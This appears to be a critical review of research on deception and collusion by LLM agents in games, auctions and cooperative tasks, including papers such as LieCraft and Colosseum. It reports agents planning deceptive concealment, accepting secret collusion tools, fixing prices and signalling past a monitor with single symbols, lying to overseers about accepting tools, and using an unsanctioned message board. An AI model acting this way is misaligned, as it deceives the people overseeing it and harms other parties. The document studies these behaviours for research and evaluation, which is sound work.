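Any method that labels messages will miss an agent that deceives by not sending one. In Shi's settlement experiment, this gap changed which group looked more deceptive. All four agents had the goal of keeping the settlement alive in one condition, while in another each agent's goal was to finish with the most resources. A judge model compared each agent's private plan with what the agent then said.

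| | Shared goal | Competing goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages per agent per round** | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| **Checkable messages labelled deceptive** | 28.7% | 21.7% |
| **Agent turns with planned deception** | 4.8% | 24.7% |
| **Share of those turns with no deceptive message** | 61.1% | 92.9% |

The competing agents were about five times as deceptive as the agents with a shared goal when judged by their plans, but less deceptive when judged by their messages. They mostly carried out their deceptive plans by saying nothing or by leaving things out of a truthful report. They did this in about 23% of their turns, which a count of deceptive messages would have missed.

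The case for counting plans as well as messages is strong, but the numbers are less reliable. The program counted reports that agents passed on from each other as fabrications, and agents with a shared goal had more reason to pass them on. Shi also suggests that many of these agents' false claims were unplanned inventions, which are closer to error than to deception. An agent that hides a food supply may leave its rivals ignorant without giving them a false belief, so some of what Shi calls deception is ordinary secrecy. The experiment also used only one model, at a low reasoning setting.

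### Games with hidden roles

Many studies of lying use social-deduction games, in which some players have a secret role and the others try to work out who they are. In Werewolf, the werewolves secretly kill a villager each night, and by day all survivors debate and vote on whom to eliminate. In Avalon, small teams go on quests that traitors can secretly sabotage. One loyal player, Merlin, knows who the traitors are but must help the others without revealing himself. In Among Us, Crewmates win by completing tasks or voting out every Impostor, and Impostors win once they are as numerous as the Crewmates.

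These games suit research on lying because players have to lie or detect lies to do well, and because the program records every player's role. A researcher can therefore check whether an Impostor denied its role and whether the Crewmates voted for the right player.

The same design makes the games a poor test of alliances. Players' assigned roles determine their allies, so a Crewmate has to find out who its allies are but can't choose or change them. In C2C or So Long Sucker, by contrast, any two players can join forces.

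### Deception in Among Us

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us. Every player used Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024. The researchers ran 100 games for each of 11 combinations of group size (four to eight players) and number of Impostors. When a player reported a body or called an emergency meeting, the agents spoke for three rounds and then voted in private.

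Gemini sorted 34,882 utterances by the speaker's purpose. Directives, which try to get others to act ("Let's all check Electrical next"), made up 98.1% of Impostors' utterances and 99.3% of Crewmates'. Representatives, which assert that something is true, made up 1.7% and 0.5%, so Impostors denied and explained slightly more often than Crewmates, though still rarely. Promises and expressions of feeling were even rarer.

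These percentages are less reliable than they look. Gemini labelled each utterance three times, and all three labels matched in only 40.9% of cases. If each run had labelled 98% of the utterances as directives, the labels would have matched in at least 94% of cases. Gemini must therefore have chosen another label at least about a fifth of the time, on average across the runs. The published shares depend heavily on how the researchers combined the runs.

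Gemini also sorted the utterances by type of deception, this time much more consistently. Its labels matched those of human coders on 86% of a sample of 50, while the humans agreed with each other on 73%.

| Type | What the speaker does | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Stays vague or noncommittal | 91.2% |
| Falsification | States something false | 2.2% |
| Concealment | Leaves out relevant facts | 0.7% |
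| Missing | Produces nothing the judge can classify | 6.0% |

Milkowski and Weninger describe these as shares of deceptive utterances and conclude that the agents prefer ambiguity to outright lies. But their categories include no label for honest speech, and their results by role include Crewmates, who have no secret role to hide. A judge without an "honest" option may well have classified harmless suggestions as equivocation. The 91.2% is therefore not the share of deceptive messages, and the study does not establish that share. The agents also made few factual claims, so one would expect few outright lies.

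Deception did not clearly help anyone win. The mix of deception types hardly differed between winning and losing games (p = 0.22), and none of the types predicted the result. Impostors won most games, and won more often when there were more of them. The amount of talk made almost no difference to who won. Crews that voted out more players won more often, but this is partly because the rules let a crew win by voting out every Impostor.

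Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections, which the researchers interpret as a response to social pressure. Those games probably also had more meetings, so there were more utterances to label.

*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), an earlier study, suggests that persuasive talk can matter when players differ in ability. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played a similar murder game, and the more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because it argued better in discussion, not because it acted differently. This is compatible with Milkowski and Weninger's result, because they gave every player the same model and so could not test whether a better liar beats a worse one.

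### Choosing to deceive in LieCraft

In most social-deduction games, a model that lies is only playing its assigned role. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets models choose their role. Before each of three missions, each of the five players secretly chooses to be a Cooperator, who helps the mission, or a Defector, who sabotages it. Defectors learn everyone's role, while Cooperators know only their own.

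The players then take turns choosing a card from a shared hand. The program shuffles the played cards before revealing them, so nobody can be sure who played a harmful one. Even a group of perfect Cooperators will sometimes have to play harmful cards. The players discuss the cards and vote on whether to continue. At the end, the Cooperators can accuse somebody. Defectors earn a bonus for successful sabotage if the Cooperators don't catch them.

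The same rules appear in ten settings, from a fantasy quest to a hospital. The researchers ran over 1,000 games with 12 models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often five of the models chose to be Cooperators.

| Model | All settings | Fantasy | Crime | Policing | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 76% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 71% | 57% | 86% | 99% |
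| Qwen2.5 | 78% | 12% | 71% | 87% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 85% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 13% | 16% | 22% | 23% |

Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models willingly take on unethical roles, but this overstates Claude's willingness. Assuming Claude made about as many choices in each setting, more than 90% of its defections came from the fantasy and crime settings. The crime setting reverses the moral roles, so a Defector there seems to be helping undercover police. This reversal also makes the other models' averages harder to interpret.

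GPT-4o labelled the Defectors' successful deceptive messages. Outright falsehoods were rare, as in Among Us, and made up at most 9% of any model's successful deceptive messages. Most models mainly steered the discussion without stating a falsehood. Both Gemma models relied entirely on shifting blame. GPT-4o's labels closely matched human judgments on a sample of 100 messages, which makes them more trustworthy than the speech categories in the Among Us study.

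Models that were better at identifying Defectors also tended to be better at sabotage. Claude had the highest overall skill rating and won nearly half of its games as a Defector. But it rarely defected, and mostly did so in two settings, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would deceive in a hospital or a bank.

### A disposition to deceive, or competent play?

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model lies in a game. On one view, the lies show only that the model understands the rules. A poker player who bluffs isn't dishonest, because everyone at the table has agreed to a game with bluffing in it, and an Impostor who confesses is just playing badly. Olson and colleagues discuss this objection using the term "magic circle", which means a space where players suspend ordinary social rules. In the party game that *Beyond Static Truthfulness Benchmarks* is based on,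 each player has to tell two truths and one lie, so a model that refused to lie would be breaking the rules.

The Among Us data in *Telling FIBS* support this view. Crewmates gain little by lying, and they rarely lied. The researchers obtained 1,616 false statements from Crewmates only by instructing the models to make them. If the models had a general tendency to lie, it should have shown up in both roles.

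LieCraft also sets its rewards to favor defection. Under the paper's assumptions, a lone Defector's expected score is 3 to 10 points higher than a Cooperator's, so a model that only maximized its points would usually defect.

On the other view, the rules can't be the whole explanation, because models behave so differently under the same rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 20% of the time and Claude 95%. Claude had the highest rating, so its restraint wasn't due to a lack of skill. The researchers also used versions of the open models altered to remove the tendency to refuse requests. The altered versions of Gemma and DeepSeek defected much more often, although they played worse. This suggests that something other than understanding the rules had kept the original models from defecting more.

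Shi adds that games with assigned roles don't separate the ability to deceive from the inclination to do so. He counts LieCraft among them, although its players choose their roles. In his own repeated games, agents had no secret roles but still planned to break their word. This is a practical concern for anyone who deploys an agent, because real work also has targets and rewards, and an agent that treats a negotiation as a game to win may be deceptive there too.

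Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

- **Change the story and keep the payoffs.** If lying is just good play, it should depend on the payoffs or on whether the story sounds like a game. LieCraft gives a mixed answer. Qwen2.5 defected in 88% of its choices in the fantasy setting and in no more than 29% in any other, as the game explanation predicts. Gemma 3 27B did almost the opposite, defecting in 15% of its choices in fantasy and 88% in policing. But every setting kept the points and the hidden roles, so a model could still recognise a game.
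- **Make honesty pay.** An agent that lies to win should stop when lying costs it points. If it continues, researchers should first check that it has understood the scoring, since a confused agent could behave the same way.
- **Forbid lying but keep the reward for it.** A model that lied only because the rules allowed it would stop. One that lied to get the reward might not.
- **Test the same models outside games.** *LH-DECEPTION* has one agent carry out a long series of connected tasks while another supervises and evaluates its work. No rule of a game gives the worker permission to mislead its supervisor. If the models that defected most in LieCraft also deceived most there, the game results would say something about their general behaviour. Olson and colleagues did not make this comparison.

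## Private channels and collusion

Whether lying or secretly cooperating in a game is dishonest depends partly on what the players have agreed to. Planning an attack in private is a normal part of Diplomacy, but poker players who secretly tell each other their cards are cheating.

### When an alliance is collusion

Collusion is coordination, usually hidden, by some players at the expense of others whom the rules or the designer meant to protect. One can distinguish it from a legitimate coalition by asking who loses, whether the rules allow the arrangement, and whether the losers know about it.

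| | Who loses? | Do the rules allow it? | Is it hidden? | Collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diplomacy alliance** | The players it attacks | Yes | Often | No |
| **Bidding ring**, whose members agree not to bid against each other | The seller | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| **Two card players who share their hands** | The other players | Not if hands are private | Yes | Yes |

All three arrangements hurt somebody and can be secret, so the rules distinguish them. Diplomacy gives every player the same chance to talk in private, and everyone knows the others are doing it. A seller, by contrast, relies on the bidders to compete. Secrecy still matters because people can't defend themselves against an arrangement they don't know about. A seller who knew about a bidding ring, for example, could set a minimum price or cancel the sale.

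When the rules don't mention an arrangement, it is unclear whether it counts as fair play. Two Cattle Trade bidders who held back for each other would hurt the auctioneer, but a designer might allow this because the buy-right already gives the auctioneer a defence.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) uses a formal definition of collusion from Foxabbott and colleagues (2023). At least two players must each earn more on average than they would without the suspected collusion, and their victims must each earn less. Researchers can check this without knowing anyone's intentions. But the definition doesn't require rule-breaking or secrecy, so a successful Diplomacy alliance would also count as collusion.

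### Offering agents a secret tool

Zeng and Rudzicz wanted to know whether agents would accept a means of colluding if they were free to refuse it. They offered two tools. A secret channel lets two players exchange a message each turn, and a secret hint gives both of them the same strategic advice. Either tool needs the consent of two agents:

1. The program offers the tool to one agent, which accepts or refuses. Refusing carries no penalty.
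2. An agent that accepts names a partner.
3. The partner receives an invitation and makes its own decision.
4. The tool starts working only if both accept. The other players don't find out.

In the standard version, the agent read that the game designer was providing the tool and that the tool would help the pair outscore or eliminate the others. It also read, "This tool is unfair to other players."

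The researchers used two games, each with four players. In Liar's Bar, players take turns laying one to three cards face down and claiming they all match the round's target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses the challenge fires a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers, so each loss is more dangerous than the last. In Cleanup, players move around a small grid and score a point for each apple they reach. Pollution builds up in a river and eventually stops new apples from growing. A player can clean the river, which earns no points but helps everyone, or "zap" a neighbour to freeze it for five steps.

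### Which models accepted

Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. Zeng and Rudzicz then rewrote the offer in neutral terms, removing any mention of unfairness or eliminating opponents but still telling agents that the tool was private and that the other players didn't know about it. Both models that had refused now accepted at least some of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate for the channel rose from 0% to 100%. The table also includes four newer models that the researchers later tested in Liar's Bar.

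| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hint, called unfair | Hint, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten of the first twelve** | 100% | 100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
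| **Claude Opus 5** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused every time when the researchers left out the word "unfair" but kept the talk of fighting and eliminating other players, so that word alone does not explain its refusals. It seems to have refused more because of the stated aim of hurting the others than because of the privacy.

The two models also didn't accept every tool described in neutral wording. When the researchers used similar wording for tools open to all players, Qwen2.5-72B refused them all. Claude refused an analysis tool every time and accepted a guidance tool in 37% of cases.

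GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the private channel, but only 30% of them led to a working channel, because it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner and Claude refused. With the hint, the figure was 3%. One model that refuses can therefore block many of the alliances that others want.

### What changed in play

Zeng and Rudzicz tested the tools in actual games with only four models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They ran each condition three times, with 50 games of Liar's Bar or 20 of Cleanup per run, and introduced the tools partway through. The table shows the average score per player per game before and after the tools were introduced.

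| | Allies | Other players |
|---|---|---|
| **Liar's Bar, channel** | 10.33 → 31.80 | 2.99 → 3.06 |
| **Liar's Bar, hint** | 11.88 → 21.89 | 2.36 → 3.08 |
| **Liar's Bar, same players without a tool** | 8.36 → 8.65 | 3.90 → 3.89 |
| **Cleanup, channel** | 6.79 → 5.87 | 5.54 → 0.32 |
| **Cleanup, hint** | 6.35 → 6.61 | 6.19 → 0.06 |

In Liar's Bar, the allies with a private channel challenged 30.7% of the time, down from 97.6%. The researchers searched the allies' messages for typical phrases and found that about 80% mentioned the sender's cards and 74% contained a promise not to challenge. The small models were sometimes confused. For example, a player called Luke once proposed to his partner that they take down "Lily and Luke", naming himself as a target.

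Zeng and Rudzicz's published prompts cast doubt on their claim that the agents came up with the promises unprompted. The partner's invitation to share the hint includes a commitment never to challenge the other player, and according to the paper, the channel's invitation follows the same template. One of the messages begins "As per our alliance rules". The hint itself also includes an instruction for both allies never to challenge each other. These games are therefore better evidence that small models can carry out such a plan than that they would come up with it themselves.

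The allies' scores tripled with the channel, but the other players did not lose points. Zeng and Rudzicz note that the others averaged 3.06 points with the channel and 3.89 in games without a tool, but that gap existed before the channel opened, so the channel can't have caused it. The four players' combined score rose from about 27 points per game to about 70, probably because Liar's Bar rewards players for letting honest claims pass and for emptying their hands unchallenged. The others were still less likely to win, because the player with the most points wins.

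The result in Cleanup was almost the reverse. With the channel, the other players' scores fell sharply, but the allies gained nothing. The allies still used about 65% of their actions to zap, but probably aimed at the other players instead of each other. Zapped players freeze and can't collect apples or clean. The other players had spent 31% of their actions on cleaning, compared with 3% for the allies, so freezing them probably meant that fewer apples grew. The combined score fell from about 25 to about 12.

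Play with the channel didn't clearly meet the formal definition of collusion in either game. The allies gained in Liar's Bar, but the other players didn't lose points. In Cleanup, the allies hurt the other players without gaining anything themselves. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude from running totals that the Cleanup allies did better than in games without a tool, but the averages after the channel opened were almost equal (5.87 and 5.96). Three runs with one set of small models are also weak evidence of how larger models would use these tools.

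### Does accepting the tool show a wish to collude?

Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer because the other players have not agreed to the tool and can't detect it, and because in real deployments an outsider with bad intentions might supply such a tool. GPT-4.1 acknowledged the unfairness in 36 of 40 explanations for accepting, about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when refusing (35 of 40).

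But the agents also had reason to think the tool was part of the game. Their instructions were to maximise their points and chances of survival, and the designer was offering the tool, so using it was arguably within the rules, even if it gave two players an advantage.

When the tool no longer came from the designer, GPT-4.1 accepted the channel 52% of the time, down from 100%, although most models accepted it as often as before. Without the instruction to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint only 14% of the time but still always accepted the channel. Its decisions therefore depended partly on what the game appeared to require.

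Accepting the neutral offer is weaker evidence of a wish to collude, because an agent could want a private channel for an ordinary alliance. The experiment does show that most of the models accepted a tool even when told it was unfair. A clearer test would forbid private communication in the rules, then record which agents accept the channel anyway and how they use it.

Denying a choice may also reveal how an agent sees it. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a tool when records showed that they had. The agents denied it in 72 of 456 replies about secret tools, almost always after learning that the observer would see only their public reports. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 denied accepting secret tools but never fair ones, which suggests that they saw the secret tools as something to hide. Claude Sonnet 5 also denied accepting fair tools, so its denials are harder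 to interpret. Claude Opus 5 never denied accepting either kind.

### Sellers who can write to each other

Agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages, but a private channel lets them discuss prices directly. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* tested this with five sellers and five buyers, all running on GPT-4.1. In each of 30 rounds, sellers set asking prices for a unit of metal and buyers made bids. When a bid reached an asking price, that buyer and seller traded at the midpoint between the two. Each unit cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer, and the researchers took $90 as the competitive price.

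In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to the other sellers. The instructions did not suggest using the messages to fix prices. In ten other sessions, the sellers could not message each other. The table gives averages with 95% intervals.

| | Trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| **With a channel** | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $450.60 (380.92 to 521.33) |
| **Without a channel** | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | $612.82 (385.01 to 919.44) |

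With the channel, sellers' asking prices were higher and more alike. A judge model also found more signs of coordination in the sellers' private planning. However, the average trade price was only $2.81 higher, and the sellers earned less. The intervals overlap for both trade price and earnings, so neither difference is certain.

High asking prices can reduce profit by putting off buyers. Dividing the total profit by the average profit per lot suggests roughly 43 trades per session with the channel and 79 without it. If that estimate is right, the buyers paid more and bought less. The sellers had some success in colluding to raise prices, but this did not increase their profit.

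The researchers also warned sellers that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded, and had another model monitor their messages. If the monitor found clear collusion, the program limited all further messages to five characters. The average trade price fell to $86.24, although some sellers kept signalling with a single arrow or tilde.

When the sellers also received a message from their chief executive, who threatened to decommission them if their profit margins were too low and told them management was tracking their average price, that average rose to $96.16 despite the monitoring. The increase is weak evidence of collusion, because each seller had a reason to charge more even without the others' cooperation.

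### Collusion against a shared goal

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are supposed to cooperate on tasks such as assigning software jobs, transferring hospital patients or scheduling meetings. The agents share a joint reward, so a group that pursues its own goal at the expense of that reward is working against the designer's intent.

The researchers used three measures:

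- **Regret** is the gap between the best possible joint reward and the reward the agents achieved.
- **Coalition advantage** compares how far the coalition's members and the other agents fell short of what each could have earned by choosing differently. It is positive if the coalition's members fell less short.
- **A judge score** from 0 to 5 rates how collusive the messages look. The judge was GPT-5.4.

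One study of 19 models gave two agents a secret channel and compared the results with games in which all agents used one public channel. In a second version, the pair was also told to maximise its own combined reward.

| | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret channel only** | 11 | 2 |
| **Secret channel and instruction** | 15 | 15 |

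Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel, even when not told to. The finding that 11 of the 19 models showed a rise in advantage is weak support for this, because any rise counts, however small. If the channel made no difference, about half the models would show a rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so about one time in three. Chance would produce 15 or more only about one time in 100.

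An extra channel can also help a pair plan better. In one message that the paper presents as unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which is ordinary teamwork. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the extra communication. Giving the pair an extra public channel instead of a private one would help separate the two.

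Agents that planned collusion in their messages often did not carry it out in their moves, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Some pairs also gained an advantage although their messages looked harmless. When the pair had the instruction, at least 11 of the 15 models with more suspicious messages also gained some advantage. But the models with the largest increases in judge score did not gain the most, and the correlation between that increase and the advantage gained was slightly negative (−0.14).

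Some plans failed because the colluders had too little power or got in each other's way. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of department agents often did not. In the software task, colluders who falsely claimed authority sometimes did worse because they all went for the same job.

Measuring lost joint reward can also fail to detect successful collusion. When the researchers told coalitions to benefit themselves without lowering the joint reward, those that included the supply agent did well, while overall regret stayed about the same as without collusion. Only a measure that compares the coalition with the other agents could reveal this.

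The researchers supplied the channel in all these experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports a case outside competitive games in which agents used an unsanctioned channel. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board.

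## Adding communication to a benchmark and scoring it

A designer who adds a communication channel to a benchmark has to decide how freely agents can write in it. Freer formats give agents more ways to use messages but make those messages harder to score.

| Format | What agents can do | What a tester can measure |
|---|---|---|
| **No channel** | Signal through moves | Moves and results |
| **Fixed vocabulary** | Send one of a few set messages, such as an accusation | How often agents send each message and what they do next |
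| **Structured proposals** | Propose, accept and refuse deals in a set form | Every agreement and every breach |
| **Free text beside binding offers** | Argue and bluff in words, but commit only through a separate action | The exact terms of every deal, plus the arguments if a judge labels them |
| **Free text alone** | Say anything, including vague or conditional promises | Moves and results, with a parser or judge for everything else |

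*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) limits players to a fixed set of messages, such as an accusation or a vote, in two of its games with hidden information. A program can count these messages without interpreting them, but players can't explain their suspicions or offer a deal the designer did not foresee.

### Structured proposals in Diplomacy

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, added formal contracts to programs that had learned no-press Diplomacy. The programs were not language models and exchanged no sentences. They used one of two protocols:

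- Under Mutual Proposal, the only possible contract is peace for the coming turn. It takes effect if both players propose it, and it bars each from entering the other's provinces and supply centres or helping anyone else to do so.
- Under Propose-Choose, a player can offer each opponent a contract that fixes all the orders of both sides for the coming turn. Each player then picks one of the contracts it has made or received, and a contract takes effect only if both sides pick it.

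To find a good contract, a program simulates the next turn with and without each candidate. It looks for a contract with a high value of (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *u* and *d* are a player's estimated chances of winning with and without the contract. The product is low if either player gains little, so this method favours contracts that the other player is likely to accept.

When contracts were binding, communicating players won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. These ratios overstate how much the communicating players gained. Their advantage grew as more players could communicate, so the largest ratio presumably comes from games with six communicating players and one silent player. If every game has one winner, each communicating player won about 15.6% of those games, slightly more than the 14.3%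 expected with seven equal players, while the silent player won only 6.3%.

Kramár and colleagues then made the contracts non-binding. Because a contract lists permitted orders, a program can detect every breach without a judge. An agent that expected its partners to keep their contracts, but chose its own orders freely, won two to three times as often as agents that always kept theirs.

Some agents could punish a broken deal by then choosing orders based on their own chance of winning minus the deal breaker's. Where these agents outnumbered the deal breakers, they won more often.

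Finally, the researchers tuned a deal breaker to do as well as possible against six punishing agents. It learned to keep 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts and to wait for a moment when a breach would gain it a lot and the others could do little in return. On average, that moment came after turn 80. It won just over half of the games in which it broke a contract, but overall it won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than the punishing agents. An agent that cheats whenever cheating is worthwhile can therefore have a follow-through rate near 100%, so a tester should also record when each breach happened and what the agent gained from it.

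This precision limits the contracts to the next turn. An agent cannot propose a lasting alliance, lie about a third player or argue that a deal is fair.

### Keeping offers separate from words

In free conversation, "I've seen these sell for $70" could be an offer, a hint or a remark about the market. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by giving buyers and sellers one tool for sending messages, another for making offers, and a third for accepting or rejecting the other side's offer. The two sides have a deal only when one of them accepts the other's offer.

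A program can then score every negotiation. If the buyer would pay at most *b*, the seller would accept at least *s*, and they agree on a price *p*, the buyer's share of the gains is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*). With limits of $100 and $60 and a price of $70, the buyer gets 75%.

Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations this way, with five models playing both roles over the same 600 products. In a third of the cases, no price suited both sides, and sellers rarely accepted a loss in those, with rates from 0% for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1. The most successful model opened far above its cost and then made concessions. But the prompt had recommended aggressive opening offers, so the result may partly reflect how well each model followed that advice. All the agents had the message tool, so the tournament does not show what the messages contributed. Repeating it without that tool would allow the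 comparison.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) compared free conversation with offers in a fixed format, running 30 trials per condition with each of two small Llama models. With the fixed format, every trial ended in agreement. In free conversation, the smaller model's success rate was 70% in a first run and 90% after they improved the program that detected agreements. They then read the three remaining failures and found that two were agreements the program had missed, one because "ACCEPT" was not on its own line. The true rate was about 97%, so nearly all of the fixed format's apparent advantage came from the scoring.

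### Scoring moves, reasoning and messages separately

*M3-BENCH* has 24 mixed-motive games, from a single prisoner's dilemma to Werewolf. Xie and colleagues ran them in a silent version and a version with free text, with 50 episodes for each pairing and condition. They tested 11 models, along with simple programs and 50 people. Each player gets three scores:

- The behaviour score comes from fixed rules applied to moves and results, such as how often a player cooperates or retaliates.
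- The reasoning score comes from a judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, which rates the player's written reasons on points such as motives and beliefs about the opponent.
- The communication score also relies on a judge model. It gives each message one of 15 labels, such as promise, threat or concession. The score also takes into account what followed the message and whether the player's moves matched it.

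In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the last. The judge's score for self-interest in Kimi's reasoning rose from 34 out of 100 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six. Kimi's messages stayed friendly, but the score for the strength of their commitments fell from 79 to 55. An observer could have used either the reasoning or the messages to anticipate the defection.

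The models built for long reasoning tended to score well for reasoning and poorly for communication, a pattern Xie and colleagues call "overthink-undercommunicate". In the hardest group of games, for example, GPT-5 Pro scored 92.0 for reasoning, 82.2 for behaviour and 66.8 for communication. Xie and colleagues also conclude that people were much more consistent across the three scores than models. This is true of most of the models, but Claude Opus 4.5's scores are about as close together as people's in the three hardest games listed in the main results. It is also unclear what consistency means here, because 80 points for cooperation and 80 points for clear messages measure different things.

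Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and a contestant, and it had the highest communication score in the hardest games. Xie and colleagues checked whether judges favoured models from their own developer and report no significant bias. The main findings also held when a second judge scored a subset of episodes.

The overall score can mislead when comparing silent games with games that allow messages, because by default it averages whichever scores are available, and only games with messages have a communication score. If GPT-5 Pro had the same behaviour and reasoning scores in both versions of the hardest games, its overall score would be 87.1 without messages and 80.3 with them, even though it had played equally well. The behaviour score alone gives a fairer comparison.

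### Results depend on who else is playing

An agent's win rate depends on its opponents. In the main ranking of Cattle Trade, the auction and bluffing game, DeepSeek v3.2 is above EconomyAgent, the program that limits its spending. But when Müller and Müller tested a single language model against three programs, DeepSeek's average score was lower than every program's, including EconomyAgent's. Line-ups with two copies of the card-counting TrackerAgent were especially hard, and only Gemini 3 Flash still won most of its games against them.

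Rating models partly correct for differences in opponents' strength. Müller and Müller use TrueSkill, which represents each player's skill as an estimate with a margin of uncertainty. Finishing ahead of a highly rated opponent raises the estimate more than finishing ahead of a weak one. TrueSkill uses only the finishing order, so Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranks below TrackerAgent, which won more often but had a lower median score.

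Gemini 3 Flash has the highest rating, 30.1, and TrackerAgent is second with 28.7. Their standard deviations are about 1.1 and 1.2, so if the errors are independent, there is roughly a one in five chance that TrackerAgent is the better player.

A single rating also assumes that skill is transitive: if one agent beats a second, it should not lose to a third that is only as good as the second. The results for the Diplomacy agents of Kramár and colleagues don't fit this assumption, so one number for each type of agent cannot represent them. Agents that always keep contracts and agents that punish breaches play identically when nobody cheats, so their ratings should be equal. Yet agents that break contracts beat the ones that never punish and lose to a majority of the ones that do.

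Alliances also make wins harder to interpret. Suppose Player 4 can no longer win a game of Cattle Trade and sells its last cow cheaply to Player 1, which wins because of it. If Player 1 earned this help by negotiating well, the win reflects a skill that the benchmark should measure. If Player 4 chose at random or favours copies of its own model, the win does not reflect that skill. A tester can distinguish these cases by hiding the models' names and seating each agent with many different partners, since a skilled negotiator should find help in most groups.

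An empirical meta-game treats the choice of agent as a move in a larger game. Researchers play every line-up of agents many times and record each agent's average result for each line-up in a table, instead of reducing the results to one number per agent. They can then find the best agent to field against given opponents, or look for an equilibrium, a mix of agents in which nobody would gain by fielding a different one.

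Kramár and colleagues did part of this when they searched for the best deal breaker against six punishing agents, using over 40,000 games for each setting. They found that a population of punishing agents is only close to an equilibrium, because an agent can do slightly better by cheating on very rare occasions.

Seven models can fill four seats in 210 ways if copies may play each other and seat order does not matter. At 330 games per line-up, a complete table requires 69,300 games. The table also covers only the agents in it, and a new model could change which mix is an equilibrium.

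### How well a negotiation benchmark held up

Scoreable Games is a negotiation benchmark that Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in 2024. Six parties, such as a developer and an environmental group, negotiate five issues in a construction project. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it needs. After 24 rounds, the leading party proposes a final deal. The deal succeeds if it meets the minimum for at least five parties, including the two with a veto.

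Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiments with more models and ran each version 20 times. They also tested a simple program in which each party in turn adjusts an earlier proposal until it meets that party's minimum. The table shows how often the final deal succeeded.

| | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Simple program |
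|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base game** | 55% | 80% | 85% | 63% |
| **Game 1** | 35% | 25% | 80% | 79% |
| **Game 2** | 15% | 40% | 30% | 68% |
| **Game 3** | 55% | 0% | 80% | 83% |

Mistral-Small was 25 points ahead of GPT-4o mini in the base game and 55 points behind it in Game 3. With only 20 runs, chance could explain its lead in the base game, but not the 80-point swing between the two games. A tester who used only one of these games would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

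The simple program writes no arguments, but it reached more deals than all three models in Games 2 and 3. A high success rate in this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of persuasive skill, since the parties can often find a deal by adjusting numbers.

The prompt affected GPT-4o mini's success rate much more than Qwen2.5-72B's. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four parts of the prompt, which dealt with earlier deals, other parties' preferences, candidate deals and planning. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5%, with only the part about preferences missing, to 65%, with all four missing. Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%, a range that chance alone could explain. Qwen's lead ranged from 20 to 85 percentage points, depending on the prompt.

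The original measure of leaked secrets was also unreliable. A judge model read the conversation and looked for parties that revealed their scores. But when a model omitted the tags that mark its public answer, the program published the model's private notes along with the answer. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that this formatting error accounted for most of the recorded leaks in their runs. Because of another error, the program counted an earlier proposal as the final deal if the last one was invalid, which inflated the success rate.

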